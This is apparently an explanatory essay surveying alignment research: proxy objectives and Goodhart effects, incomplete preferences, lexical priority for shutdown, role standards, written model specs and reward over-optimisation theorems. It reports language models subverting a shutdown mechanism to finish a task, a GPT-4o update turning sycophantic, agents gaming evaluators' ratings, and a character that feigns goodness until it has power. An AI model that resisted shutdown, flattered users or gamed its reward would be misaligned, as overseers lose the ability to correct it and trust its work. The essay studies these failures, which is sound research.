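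Wentworth replies that it isn't enough for an AI to contain a concept, because developers must also know where the concept is or have some other way to direct training towards it. In his example, developers train an AI to maximise how often someone presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design. The AI may understand perfectly what the person wants and still supply a design whose harmful side effects the person won't notice until after pressing the button.

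Language models developed since that exchange can usually identify what people mean by instructions in everyday language, which supports Ngo on the first task. Wentworth's example is about the second task, which better understanding doesn't solve. A model trained on the rater's approval could identify exactly what the rater means by a safe dam, correctly predict that the gates will stay shut, and still learn to write that the dam is safe.

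## Give up the complete ranking of outcomes

The approaches so far all keep an objective that can rank any two outcomes, and try to make the ranking more accurate or limit the damage where it is wrong. Some researchers think an AI can act well without a complete ranking. Several decision theorists would let an AI leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Other researchers would have it meet the standards of a role, as a good nurse or accountant does. Alex Turner, who helped devise attainable utility preservation, wants an AI to hold good values directly instead of trying to earn a high rating from an evaluator.

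### Neither better, worse nor equal

Decision theory usually assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or values both equally. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. The student had a good idea of what each choice would lead to, but found neither better than the other.

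He didn't value the two options equally either, as the small improvement test shows. Suppose he learned that he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought. If the options had been equal before, he would now prefer to fight. But he would still be torn, so they were not equal. Wang calls such options incommensurable, and preferences that leave some pairs unranked are *incomplete preferences*. A minority of philosophers think that one option is always better, or the two are equal, and that the student just doesn't know which.

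The council deciding about the dam could face the same difficulty. Suppose it accepts two views of what matters as reasonable. One gives more weight to the city's water supply and the other to the hamlet upstream. Each view scores every option:

| Option | City view | Hamlet view | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the water two metres | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise the water one metre | 7 | 3 | 3 |
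| Leave the dam alone | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Remove the dam | 0 | 6 | 0 |

An agent with incomplete preferences keeps both views and never combines them. It considers option a better than option b only if

uᵢ(a) ≥ uᵢ(b) for every view i, and uᵢ(a) > uᵢ(b) for at least one

Leaving the dam alone is better than removing it, so the agent rules out removal. It does not rank the other three options and may choose any of them. A stricter rule also discards any option that isn't the best under some weighting of the views. This eliminates the one-metre plan, because whatever weights the council uses, either the two-metre plan or leaving the dam alone scores higher. A council that wants a compromise should therefore avoid the stricter rule.

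The worst-case rule instead gives a complete ranking, with leaving the dam alone first. The result depends on the reference point, as it did with the robot that avoided lava. If the council adds 20 to every score in the hamlet column, the hamlet's priorities and the incomplete ranking stay the same, but the lowest scores become 10, 7, 6 and 0, and the worst-case rule now ranks raising the water two metres first.

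Adding views makes a worst-case planner more cautious, but it leaves an agent with incomplete preferences free to choose among more options. If an added view reverses all the city's preferences, no option beats any other, and the agent may do anything. Whether this approach is safe therefore depends on which views the designers admit and on what the agent does when options are unranked. It could ask the council or leave things as they are, but choosing at random would be a poor rule when one option is to flood a hamlet.

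### Why a complete ranking may be impossible

A complete ranking of whole futures of the world can lead to conclusions that most people reject. Many people believe that adding people with good lives doesn't make a world worse. They also believe that a world is better if its total well-being is higher and more equally distributed, and that a vast population with lives barely worth living is not better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

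Suppose a million people each have a well-being of 100. Adding a million people with a well-being of 10 doesn't make the world worse. Moving everyone to 60 then improves it, because the total is higher and the distribution is equal. In a complete ranking, "not worse" means "at least as good", so the final world must be better than the original one. Repeating the two steps eventually leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, which the ranking places above the original million.

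If preferences are incomplete, the world with the extra million can be unranked against the original, meaning it is neither worse nor at least as good, so the conclusion no longer follows. Ethicists have proved several general theorems about such conflicts. These theorems are a reason to doubt that anyone could write a complete objective for the whole future, even with unlimited time.

### What a forced choice hides

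RLHF normally makes raters choose one of two replies, so they can't report that they find the two incomparable. Suppose a council member can't rank the two-metre plan against leaving the dam alone. If she has to choose repeatedly, she picks each half the time, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives both the same score. Now the engineers add a footpath to the two-metre plan, and she prefers the new version to the original 95 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 2.9 points. The reward model must therefore predict that she would also choose the plan with the footpath over leaving the dam alone 95 per cent of the time. But she would still pick each of those about half the time, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons.

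*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that a person in this position will look irrational to an AI because she sometimes reverses her choice. In the off-switch game, an AI has less reason to defer to someone who seems irrational. Forcing people to rank every outcome could therefore make an AI less willing to accept their decisions on the questions where their values conflict.

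Letting raters answer "I can't compare these" would preserve the information, but an ordinary objective can't use it. Wang gives the example of a driverless car that chooses its path by adding up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers tune the weights until the car drives reliably, and nobody claims that the weights express a defensible view of how to distribute risk. Once the weights are set, the car can always pick a path, but the scores don't show whether the choice was hard.

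A program can instead use Pareto optimisation, which lists every option that no other option beats on all the objectives. Wang points out that such a list would include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because each is better than the other on at least one objective. Nobody finds that choice hard, so to keep clearly worse options off the list, the columns in the council's table have to be complete views of what matters, not separate objectives such as water and housing.

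Even an AI that recognised a hard choice might have trouble resolving it. People can often form a preference by deliberating, without learning any new facts. Wang argues that an AI would have to change its own objectives to do this, and that the benefits and dangers of allowing it are unclear. Asking a person to decide works for the council, but not for a car that chooses a new path many times a second.

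### The threat of losing trades

A long-standing objection to incomplete preferences is that they let other people exploit an agent. Suppose an agent has the two-metre plan with the footpath, and a trader offers to replace it with leaving the dam alone. The agent doesn't rank these two, so it may accept. The trader then offers the two-metre plan without the footpath, which the agent may accept for the same reason. The agent now has something it considers worse than what it started with. If it pays to get the footpath back, the trader can repeat the process.

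Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reply in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that agents can avoid exploitation without a single consistent ranking of all outcomes. For example, an agent can remember what it has given up and refuse anything worse. After giving up the plan with the footpath, it would reject the plan without the footpath. An agent that knows both offers in advance can also compare the final result with what it already has, and decline the first offer if the result would be worse.

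This answers the simple form of the objection, but it makes the agent's choices depend on its history. An agent that had always had the dam as it is could accept the plan without the footpath, but one that had traded for the dam as it is could not. If the agent loses its records, the trader can exploit it again. The refusals also accumulate, so after enough trades the agent may behave much as if it had a complete ranking that depends partly on the order of the offers. We can therefore be more confident about whether incomplete preferences would cost a long-running agent money than about whether they would still make it safer.

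### Priorities that nothing can outweigh

A designer can also reject the assumption that every value has an exchange rate. The 2025 paper that analyses forced choices would give a shutdown instruction *lexical priority* over an agent's task. The agent first compares options by whether they obey the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. If 1 means obeying and 0 means disobeying, then

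(1, task value of 0) ranks above (0, task value of 1,000,000)

If obeying a shutdown command outranks any gain from the task, the agent's utilities are called non-Archimedean, because no number of smaller gains adds up to the larger one. A large penalty for disobedience would not have the same effect, because a sufficiently valuable task could outweigh it. The ranking can still be complete, but the agent can decide to shut down without an accurate score for an unfamiliar outcome.

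Such a rule is harder to apply when the agent is unsure whether an action would disobey an instruction. If the agent ranks the probability of obedience above everything else, it will sacrifice any task to raise that probability by one part in a billion. Designers would probably have to limit the priority to clear instructions.

Putting an instruction in a place that is meant to have priority isn't enough to make a model prioritize it. The paper cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models including GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over the user's messages.

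### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences as the target of alignment. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and a ranking leaves out the reasons. A manager may prefer one job applicant to another because she is better qualified or because she is his cousin. The choice looks the same in the data, but the two reasons lead to different choices next time.

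They propose that each AI system should follow standards that suit its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. People who disagree about outcomes can often agree on a role. The city and the hamlet want different things from the dam, but both could accept that a safety inspector must test the spillway gates, report what remains untested and take no money from either side. An inspector who follows these rules doesn't need to know how much a drought in the city matters compared with a flood in the hamlet.

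The standard may also correct the rater who wrongly believes that the gates will open, since an inspector has to test them whatever anyone believes. This works because engineers have learned from earlier failures and written down what to check. But a new type of gate could fail in a way that none of those checks would reveal.

Roles often come with a procedure for cases nobody foresaw. An executor dealing with the 1985 will must preserve the online account, treat the beneficiaries fairly and ask a court if the wording is unclear. These duties prevent an irreversible mistake while people with the authority to do so decide whether the niece should inherit the account.

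Such procedures developed around human abilities. No executor could read the captions of forty thousand pictures and decades of business letters in an afternoon, so the profession has had little reason to decide whether one should. An AI could do it easily. The standards of a broad role also determine less in any particular case, so more depends on the system's own judgement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant, but an assistant may have to write a poem, negotiate a contract and manage a dam on the same day.

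### Written principles for cases nobody foresaw

AI companies already write standards for the assistant's role. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

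These aims can conflict. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which follows instructions only literally will help least in situations that the people directing it did not foresee. But a model that decides for itself what someone really wants substitutes its judgement for theirs. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that the user may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's later opinion as a decision the user has already made. This is close to the opposite of indirect normativity, which makes a prediction of what people would conclude on reflection the objective.

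The Spec also avoids giving the model a goal for the world as a whole. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's aim, not something for a model to pursue on its own initiative. Under one of the new rules, a model that can't tell whether its situation is real should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless somebody has explicitly told it otherwise. A model can follow a rule like this without a score for the outcome.

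Anthropic guides its Claude models with a written constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Rules are easier to check, but good character may be more useful when no rule applies. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of OpenAI's Model Spec is that many of its added examples have obvious answers, so they teach the model little about the difficult cases where it would need examples.

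Companies also have to get models to follow the principles they have written. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against their own developers' specifications, notes that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, contrary to the Spec. OpenAI attributed this to how it had weighted feedback signals. To measure compliance, OpenAI uses another model as a grader, with a short rubric for each test. If developers trained a model to score well with that grader, the score would again be a proxy objective, this time for following the principles.

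### Good values without an evaluator

Turner thinks it is a mistake to build an AI that aims for an evaluator's approval, however good the evaluator is. Turner gives the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as hard work. If he cares about the rating, he gains by fooling her, and he will get better at fooling her as he becomes cleverer.

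A boy who values hard work has no such reason to fool his mother. Before class, his friends start talking about a computer game. He expects the conversation to distract him later, so he leaves to discuss a maths problem with somebody else. He has thought of a few plans and chosen one that will help him learn, without searching all possible plans for the one that he or his mother would rate highest.

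A larger search is more likely to find a plan that the evaluator overrates, just as a hundred draws in Gans's example were far more likely than one to turn up the overrated answer. An agent that considers three ordinary plans will rarely find such a plan, but an agent that looks through a million for the highest rating may well find one. Turner would therefore avoid designs that require an evaluator never to overrate a plan, and calls this kind of grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural" in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*.

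The argument also applies to some forms of scalable oversight and indirect normativity. An AI that wants a high rating from a person with many assistants, or from a simulated philosopher who has reflected for centuries, still gains by finding a plan that the judge overrates. Turner sees the danger in agents that want the rating itself, and doesn't object to using ratings in training. A developer might reward an agent whenever it reaches a diamond and end up with an agent that wants diamonds rather than high ratings.

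Turner also expects small errors to matter less when an agent holds its values directly. Someone who loves pink diamonds and someone who loves white ones would both make diamonds if they became vastly more capable, but an agent that wants its plans to receive high diamond ratings might make none.

### Strong planning brings the search back

Critics reply that even if a capable agent considers only three plans, its habits and knowledge have already selected those three from an enormous range. The more capable the agent is, the stronger this selection must be. If its values are slightly wrong, they argue, it will select plans that serve the wrong values.

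Training could easily produce such values. Suppose the developers sometimes reward an agent for pictures of diamonds because they mistake the pictures for real diamonds. The agent may come to value the pictures, and if it is a strong planner, it will then produce a great many of them without trying to fool anyone. In the school example, the boy might come to value difficulty instead of learning, and take harder and harder courses while his marks get worse.

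Turner answers that an agent that understands itself will try to avoid situations that bring out its faults. A man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes angry, can decide not to go there. But this protects people only from faults that the agent also considers faults. The agent may think a plan is clever even if the agent's designers would call it an exploit.

Suppose an agent values diamonds and wants to make them using as little energy as possible. One process saves energy but leaves impurities, and the agent isn't sure whether the result still counts as a diamond. If it compares millions of processes, the acceptable one that uses the least energy will probably be one whose product it wrongly counts as a diamond. A wide search for efficient plans finds errors in the agent's values even though nobody designed it to look for them.

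Turner's distinction is still useful, because an agent that doesn't aim for high ratings has one less reason to deceive the people who check its work. Over-optimisation remains a problem, though, unless the agent also limits its search or has values accurate enough to withstand it. Developers would also have to instil those values through training, and when the training uses human ratings, errors in the ratings can become errors in the values. Experiments are needed to find out what values models learn from reward.

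### A character with no example to follow

Training a model to have a good character is closer to Turner's proposal than giving it a list of rules. Anthropic calls its explanation of why this might work the persona selection model. A language model learns from its training text to simulate many real and fictional people, and later training selects one of these characters as the assistant. A limited set of examples of helpfulness could then affect behaviour in many other situations, because the model has already learned how a helpful person tends to act. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes such personas as an especially tractable way to influence what AI systems do outside the situations they were trained on.

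A post from March 2026, *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, accepts this account for present models but doubts that it will hold for artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more intelligent than people. Suppose a baby is in the way of a robot going to make coffee. A friendly character wouldn't think of kicking the baby aside, and would reject the plan if the idea came up. The model can imitate that character because its training text is full of people who would never harm a baby.

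The text contains no real superintelligence, so the model would have to extrapolate what a kind superintelligence would do. Some of its decisions would involve concepts that no person has ever had. The post uses invented words to stand for such concepts, in the question of what a virtuous character would think about "plorking humanity's greenge". The character has no basis for an answer, like the medieval farmer asked about genetic engineering.

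The post also predicts that training a model to be more capable will change its character. People's values develop through experience and reflection, whereas developers would improve the model largely by rewarding it for solving problems in subjects such as programming and mathematics. There is no particular reason to expect this training to produce the values people would reach if they could choose how to become wiser. The post bases this prediction on an argument about how learning works and reports no experiment showing such a change.

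In the discussion below it, one reader points out that people who made themselves much more intelligent would have no example to follow either, so the comparison should be with a specific way of enhancing people, not an unspecified ideal. Another reader expects a model's motives to persist as it becomes more capable, because it would not suddenly start predicting what a superintelligence would do. On this view, the greater danger is a character that pretends to be good until it has power.

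This second reader also suggests first training AI systems of roughly human ability to do safety research. Their character could draw on many human examples, and they could help align more capable systems. This would require less extrapolation at first, but these AI researchers would eventually have to judge systems whose plans involve ideas that neither they nor the people in their training text had considered.

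## How far an imperfect objective can be optimised

Developers can use an imperfect score if it does damage only under extreme optimisation, because they can stop optimising before that point. If capable systems nearly always find the score's errors, developers need a much better score or a system that doesn't maximise one. In experiments with reward models, true value rises and then falls, as in Gans's example, and several theorems describe when to expect this.

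### Measuring the rise and fall

Paying people to judge enough replies to trace such a curve would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label the better reply in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

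They tried both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score R followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α measures how fast the gold score rises and β how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, which means choosing among about 1,400 replies. It returns to the starting model's level at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion replies. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

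Larger reward models had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is some evidence against the idea that more capable systems reach the harmful stage sooner, but the experiment compared only two sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

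A KL penalty affected the gold score in the same way as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

The gold model is the standard of truth in these experiments, so they measure how far a proxy departs from its rater but not the rater's own mistakes. If the rater wrongly believes that a dam's gates will open, the gold score counts the mistake as a success.

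### What more judgements can buy

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Suppose the true values of replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and are independent of one another. Developers have M comparisons, a share p of all replies is relevant to any given prompt, and the KL divergence may not exceed K. The average gain in true value is then at most

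σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The K in this formula limits the gain even when the score is perfect. Choosing the best of 1,000 replies uses a KL divergence of about 5.9, so it can gain at most 3.4 standard deviations. This limit also explains why the gold score in the 2022 experiments first rose with the square root of the divergence.

The other limit comes from the data. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the starting model cannot raise the ceiling. More comparisons can raise it, but only very slowly. If 2pM is 1,000, 2pM must grow to about a trillion to double the ceiling.

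Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3 per cent for one based on √M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

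The theorem assumes that replies are independent, so judging one reveals nothing about any other. As far as anyone can tell, replies in the scoring gap are then of average value, and choosing them gains nothing. The theorem gives an upper limit on improvement but doesn't explain why true value falls.

### When the score leaves something out

Optimising an objective that omits something people care about can make the outcome worse for them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a world with limited resources where the AI's reward covers only some of the attributes people value. They give necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such reward indefinitely drives overall value arbitrarily low.

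For example, suppose an AI divides ten units of river water between a city and the farms downstream. The true value of a split is log(city) + log(farms), so halving either supply always lowers it by the same amount. The AI's score depends only on the city's water.

| City's water (score) | Farms' water | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

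At first the AI moves water to where people need it more. After the halfway point, every further gain in score lowers true value, which falls without limit as the farms' share approaches zero.

If the value of each supply were its square root instead, giving everything to the city would reduce the total by about a quarter, from 4.24 to 3.16. How much is lost therefore depends on whether the lack of one thing can ruin an outcome, as Armstrong assumed by using the minimum over 105 variables.

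Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to get better results. The reward can refer to the whole state of the world, or people can update it over time. In the river example, a person who notices the dry fields at nine units can add the farms to the score. Updating fails if nobody sees the fields, or if the crops die before anyone acts.

### When the highest scores are mostly errors

A score can cover everything that matters and still contain errors. The result of optimising it strongly then depends partly on how common very large errors are. Wealth, for example, has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Many people are a thousand times richer than average. Height has a light tail, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult.

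Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the score as M = G + ξ, where G is the true value and ξ the error. They then ask what happens to G among outputs with ever higher scores:

| Case | Result of selecting ever higher scores |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The score stays informative and true value reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The score stops distinguishing between the top outputs, but true value still reaches its maximum |
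| Weak | True value stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | True value falls to its minimum |

If the true value G and the error ξ are jointly normal and G has the larger variance, the expected value of G rises with the proxy score. For example, if G has a variance of 2 and an independent error has a variance of 1, about two thirds of a very high score comes from G. Gao and colleagues use a similar formula to interpret their results. If the errors were independent and normal, the gold score would never fall as the proxy score rose, but in their experiments it did. They attribute the fall mainly to reward models extrapolating badly to replies unlike their training data.

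If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a light one, the very highest scores are due almost entirely to error. If the errors are also independent of true value, the selected outputs are no better than average, which is the weak case.

Majka and El-Mhamdi add an example in which large errors tend to occur in bad outputs. True value averages 1 over all outputs. If the probability that the error exceeds x is 1/x², the average true value among outputs that score above 100 is only about 0.0001, so this is the strong case. Surprisingly, true value falls faster as the score rises when the error has a lighter tail. If the probability is 1/x⁴, the average above 100 is about 0.00000001.

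But a lighter tail also makes a score above 100 much rarer, so a search has to examine many more outputs to find one. The two cases are equally bad when the searches are equally selective. Among the top-scoring one in 100 million outputs, the average true value is about one 100-millionth in both cases. The link between large errors and low value causes the failure in this example.

### How a KL penalty can fail

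A KL penalty limits the average change in behaviour, which leaves room for a very large change in something rare. Suppose a model's ordinary outputs all score 0, and one rare output has an enormous score by mistake. The model can then raise its average score without using much KL divergence:

| Starting probability of the rare output | Its score | New probability | KL divergence | Average score | Rényi divergence (order 2) |
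|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁶ | 10³ | 1% | 0.08 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 10¹² | 10⁶ | 0.39% | 0.08 | 3,900 | 16.5 |
| 1 in 10¹⁸ | 10⁹ | 0.24% | 0.08 | 2.4 million | 29.4 |

The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the output's rarity, while the score in this example grows with the square root of that rarity. The average score can therefore rise without limit while the divergence stays at 0.08. People gain almost nothing from the higher score, because the model behaves as before more than 99 per cent of the time, and they lose a great deal if the rare output is dangerous.

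Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the starting model, even with a penalty for diverging from that model. If the errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty leads to arbitrarily high true value. Their measurements of existing reward models were consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may differ.

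That finding offers limited reassurance because, as Majka and El-Mhamdi point out, this earlier work assumes that errors are independent of true value. The gold score in the 2022 experiments fell even though the proxies were ordinary reward models, so errors concentrated in poor or unfamiliar replies can probably do harm even when they are not heavy-tailed.

### A penalty for rare, large changes

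Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α:

D_α(π ‖ π₀) = (1/(α − 1)) · log Σ π(y)^α · π₀(y)^(1−α)

As α approaches 1, this divergence becomes the KL divergence. A higher α puts a larger penalty on making a rare output much more likely, as the last column of the table shows. If the developers limited the order-2 divergence to 0.08, the average score could reach about 0.29 in each row.

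This limit also changes the form of the best policy. With α = 2, the policy multiplies each output's probability by how far its score exceeds a threshold t, and drops every output below t. In Gans's example, a threshold of 0.48 drops B and leaves A with 95.5 per cent of the probability and C with 4.5 per cent. The average true value is 0.878, compared with 0.862 under the best KL penalty and 0.88 for the best quantiliser. But the new penalty only delays the shift to C. A looser limit allows a higher threshold, and at 0.62 only C remains, because the score still wrongly ranks C above A.

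Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence prevents the proxy reward from growing without limit, provided that the probability of a reward above x shrinks at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to constants, for some θ above zero. Some heavy-tailed distributions meet this condition. The bound on growth stays above zero even if the model doesn't change, so it doesn't show that growth is small. It also covers only the proxy reward, so it doesn't guarantee any true value.

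Zhang and colleagues used a stronger reward model to stand in for true value in their experiments. They gave the training reward a heavy tail by raising its size to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed, while with Rényi penalties it usually rose and levelled off. The pattern was similar when the language model learned to produce nonsense that a reward model rated highly. However, a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, and the experiments used the same penalty weight for both, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

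### Errors that help training

Some errors do no harm. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. In their simplified model, an output's logit, the number that determines its probability, changes at the rate

π(y) · (r̂(y) − average score)

Suppose a model gives the best answer (true value 1) 1 per cent of the time, a mediocre answer (0.8) 30 per cent of the time, and bad answers (−1) the rest of the time. If the scores match the true values, the mediocre answer's logit grows about 26 times as fast as the best answer's, because the model gives the mediocre answer more often. If the mediocre answer's score is wrongly −1, its logit shrinks and the best answer's grows.

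Shang and colleagues prove that training with an accurate score can take arbitrarily longer than training with this wrong one. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients, unrelated features for different answers, and a best answer that starts out sufficiently rare. It also assumes that every answer except the best and the mediocre one is worse than the model's initial average.

The helpful error still ranks the best answer highest, so it changes how quickly training reaches that answer. If an error ranks a bad answer highest, as in Gans's example, full optimisation still leads to the bad answer. But training may take a long time to find that answer if it is rare. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently improbable outputs hardly affect training of a given length. With features of length one, each extra unit of training time makes the maximum probability allowed for those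 outputs about 22,000 times smaller, so the guarantee soon becomes useless.

Partial credit can cause the same delay. When Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once, rewarding it for each one separately could leave it following only the easier one. Rewarding it only when it followed both sometimes taught it to do so. When the two instructions were about equally easy at first, either reward usually taught it both.

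These results make it harder to judge a reward model by counting its mistakes. Shang and colleagues optimised four language models against 13 reward models and adjusted the standard accuracy measure to ignore errors that are harmless according to their theory. The adjusted measure usually predicted the language models' actual improvement better, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

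### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* makes the strongest case that capable systems will find the errors in an objective. In its model, a policy π produces outcome o with probability ρ(o | π). The agent knows these probabilities and picks the policy with the highest average proxy score. The designers must choose how the proxy scores outcomes before the agent learns about its environment.

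The paper defines catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The *contemporary value* V₀ is the best average result of a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or of people's preferences. For an AI that maintains the software of an electricity grid, this is roughly the value of the grid as engineers run it today. An AI that acts at random would rarely get a change accepted, and would be even less likely to cause a blackout.

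The *primordial value* V̄ is the best average result of competently maximising a score that has nothing to do with people's preferences. According to the paper, this value is probably close to zero, because the agent would rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose. A catastrophe is an average result below a safety threshold V†, which lies between the two baselines.

Let p be the highest average probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring about any one outcome, and σ̄ the standard deviation of the primordial result. To reach the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about r*:

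(1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

where D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

This is because the designers don't know which outcomes will be reachable. Suppose there are L equally likely situations, each with its own set of reachable outcomes. The agent takes the highest-ranked outcome in whichever set it faces, so the ranking has to put a good outcome at the top of most of the L sets. Doing better than chance in one set takes D bits. If judging the outcomes in one set reveals nothing about those in another, the ranking takes L times D bits in total, and p is 1/L.

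The theorem depends on these conditions:

- True values lie between −1 and 1, have the same distribution for every outcome, and are independent of one another.
- The range of results the agent could bring about reveals nothing about which outcomes people value.
- Once r* is known, the proxy carries no further information about the environment.
- The agent fully maximises the average proxy score and breaks ties by looking only at results.
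- V̄ is not negative, and V† lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀.
- Outcomes, policies and environments form countable sets, a best policy and a best uninformed score exist, and the proxy has a first-ranked outcome, a second-ranked one and so on, with ties allowed.
- Once the agent's policy has fixed the probabilities of the outcomes, chance alone decides which one occurs.

If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, a safe objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. A comparison between two replies supplies at most one bit, so the 300,000 comparisons in the largest dataset that Aouad and colleagues used would fall short by a factor of nearly 8,000.

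By the paper's own interpretation of the formula, the requirement is the number of bits needed to find a safe outcome. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, that is about 10 bits, however long the full description of an outcome is. The paper suggests a much larger requirement because describing one complete outcome might take terabytes. Lowering the threshold V† from 0.5 to 0.05 reduces D to about 0.06 bits, so avoiding only the worst results takes about 40 times less information.

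Independence is the least realistic condition, since people who dislike one flood will dislike most others. A second theorem therefore groups outcomes into cells, so that all outcomes in a cell have the same value and the values of different cells are independent. The bound has the same form, but p is now the probability of reaching the most reachable cell. The paper argues that p could still be tiny, using the special case of a predictable environment where all outcomes in a cell are equally attainable.

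This argument is weaker if some cells are broad. Suppose one cell contains every future in which the grid works much as it does now, and the agent can always reach that cell. Then p is 1, and the bound falls to 2.3 bits. Whether a safe objective needs an enormous amount of information therefore depends on how widely people's judgements generalise. The theorem takes this as given.

### Limited optimisation can improve on the present

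A third theorem, which the paper calls Goldilocks' law, is about an agent that optimises only a little. It starts from a distribution P₀ that gives equal probability to all the policies that do best without information. It then chooses a new distribution P to maximise

λ · E[r̂] − KL(P ‖ P₀)

where a larger λ means more optimisation pressure. The theorem requires finite sets of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the policies in P₀ differ in true value. For any amount of information above zero, there is then some proxy that carries no more than that amount and some λ above zero for which the average true value exceeds V₀.

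The proof constructs a proxy by adding random noise to a scaled-down copy of r*. For any proxy, the rate at which average true value initially changes as λ increases is the covariance between proxy score and true value over the starting behaviour. Here the noise cancels out on average, so the covariance is positive, as it is in Gans's example.

The theorem shows that a good proxy and a good λ exist, but not how to find them. It also doesn't show that every flawed proxy works, or how far the improvement continues. A developer can estimate the initial effect from a sample of ordinary outputs if people can judge those outputs correctly. The developer can't use that sample to estimate the point at which a rare output such as C will dominate.

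### Which assumption each position rejects

Scalable oversight and assistance games need not assume a fixed objective. If people judge options after the agent has found what is possible, they no longer need a ranking that works in every situation. This would remove most of the factor 1/p. Gao and colleagues calculate a similar benefit for repeated RLHF, in which developers collect new ratings and train a new reward model in each of k rounds. If α and β stay the same and the distances add across rounds, the peak is k times as far from the starting model and k times as high. They expect this to fail beyond some number of rounds. The benefit also depends on the new ratings being right.

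MONA and the standards of a role don't rely on scoring outcomes. The information bound doesn't apply to rules for actions, but such rules can still be unsafe, because an agent can satisfy them in ways nobody intended.

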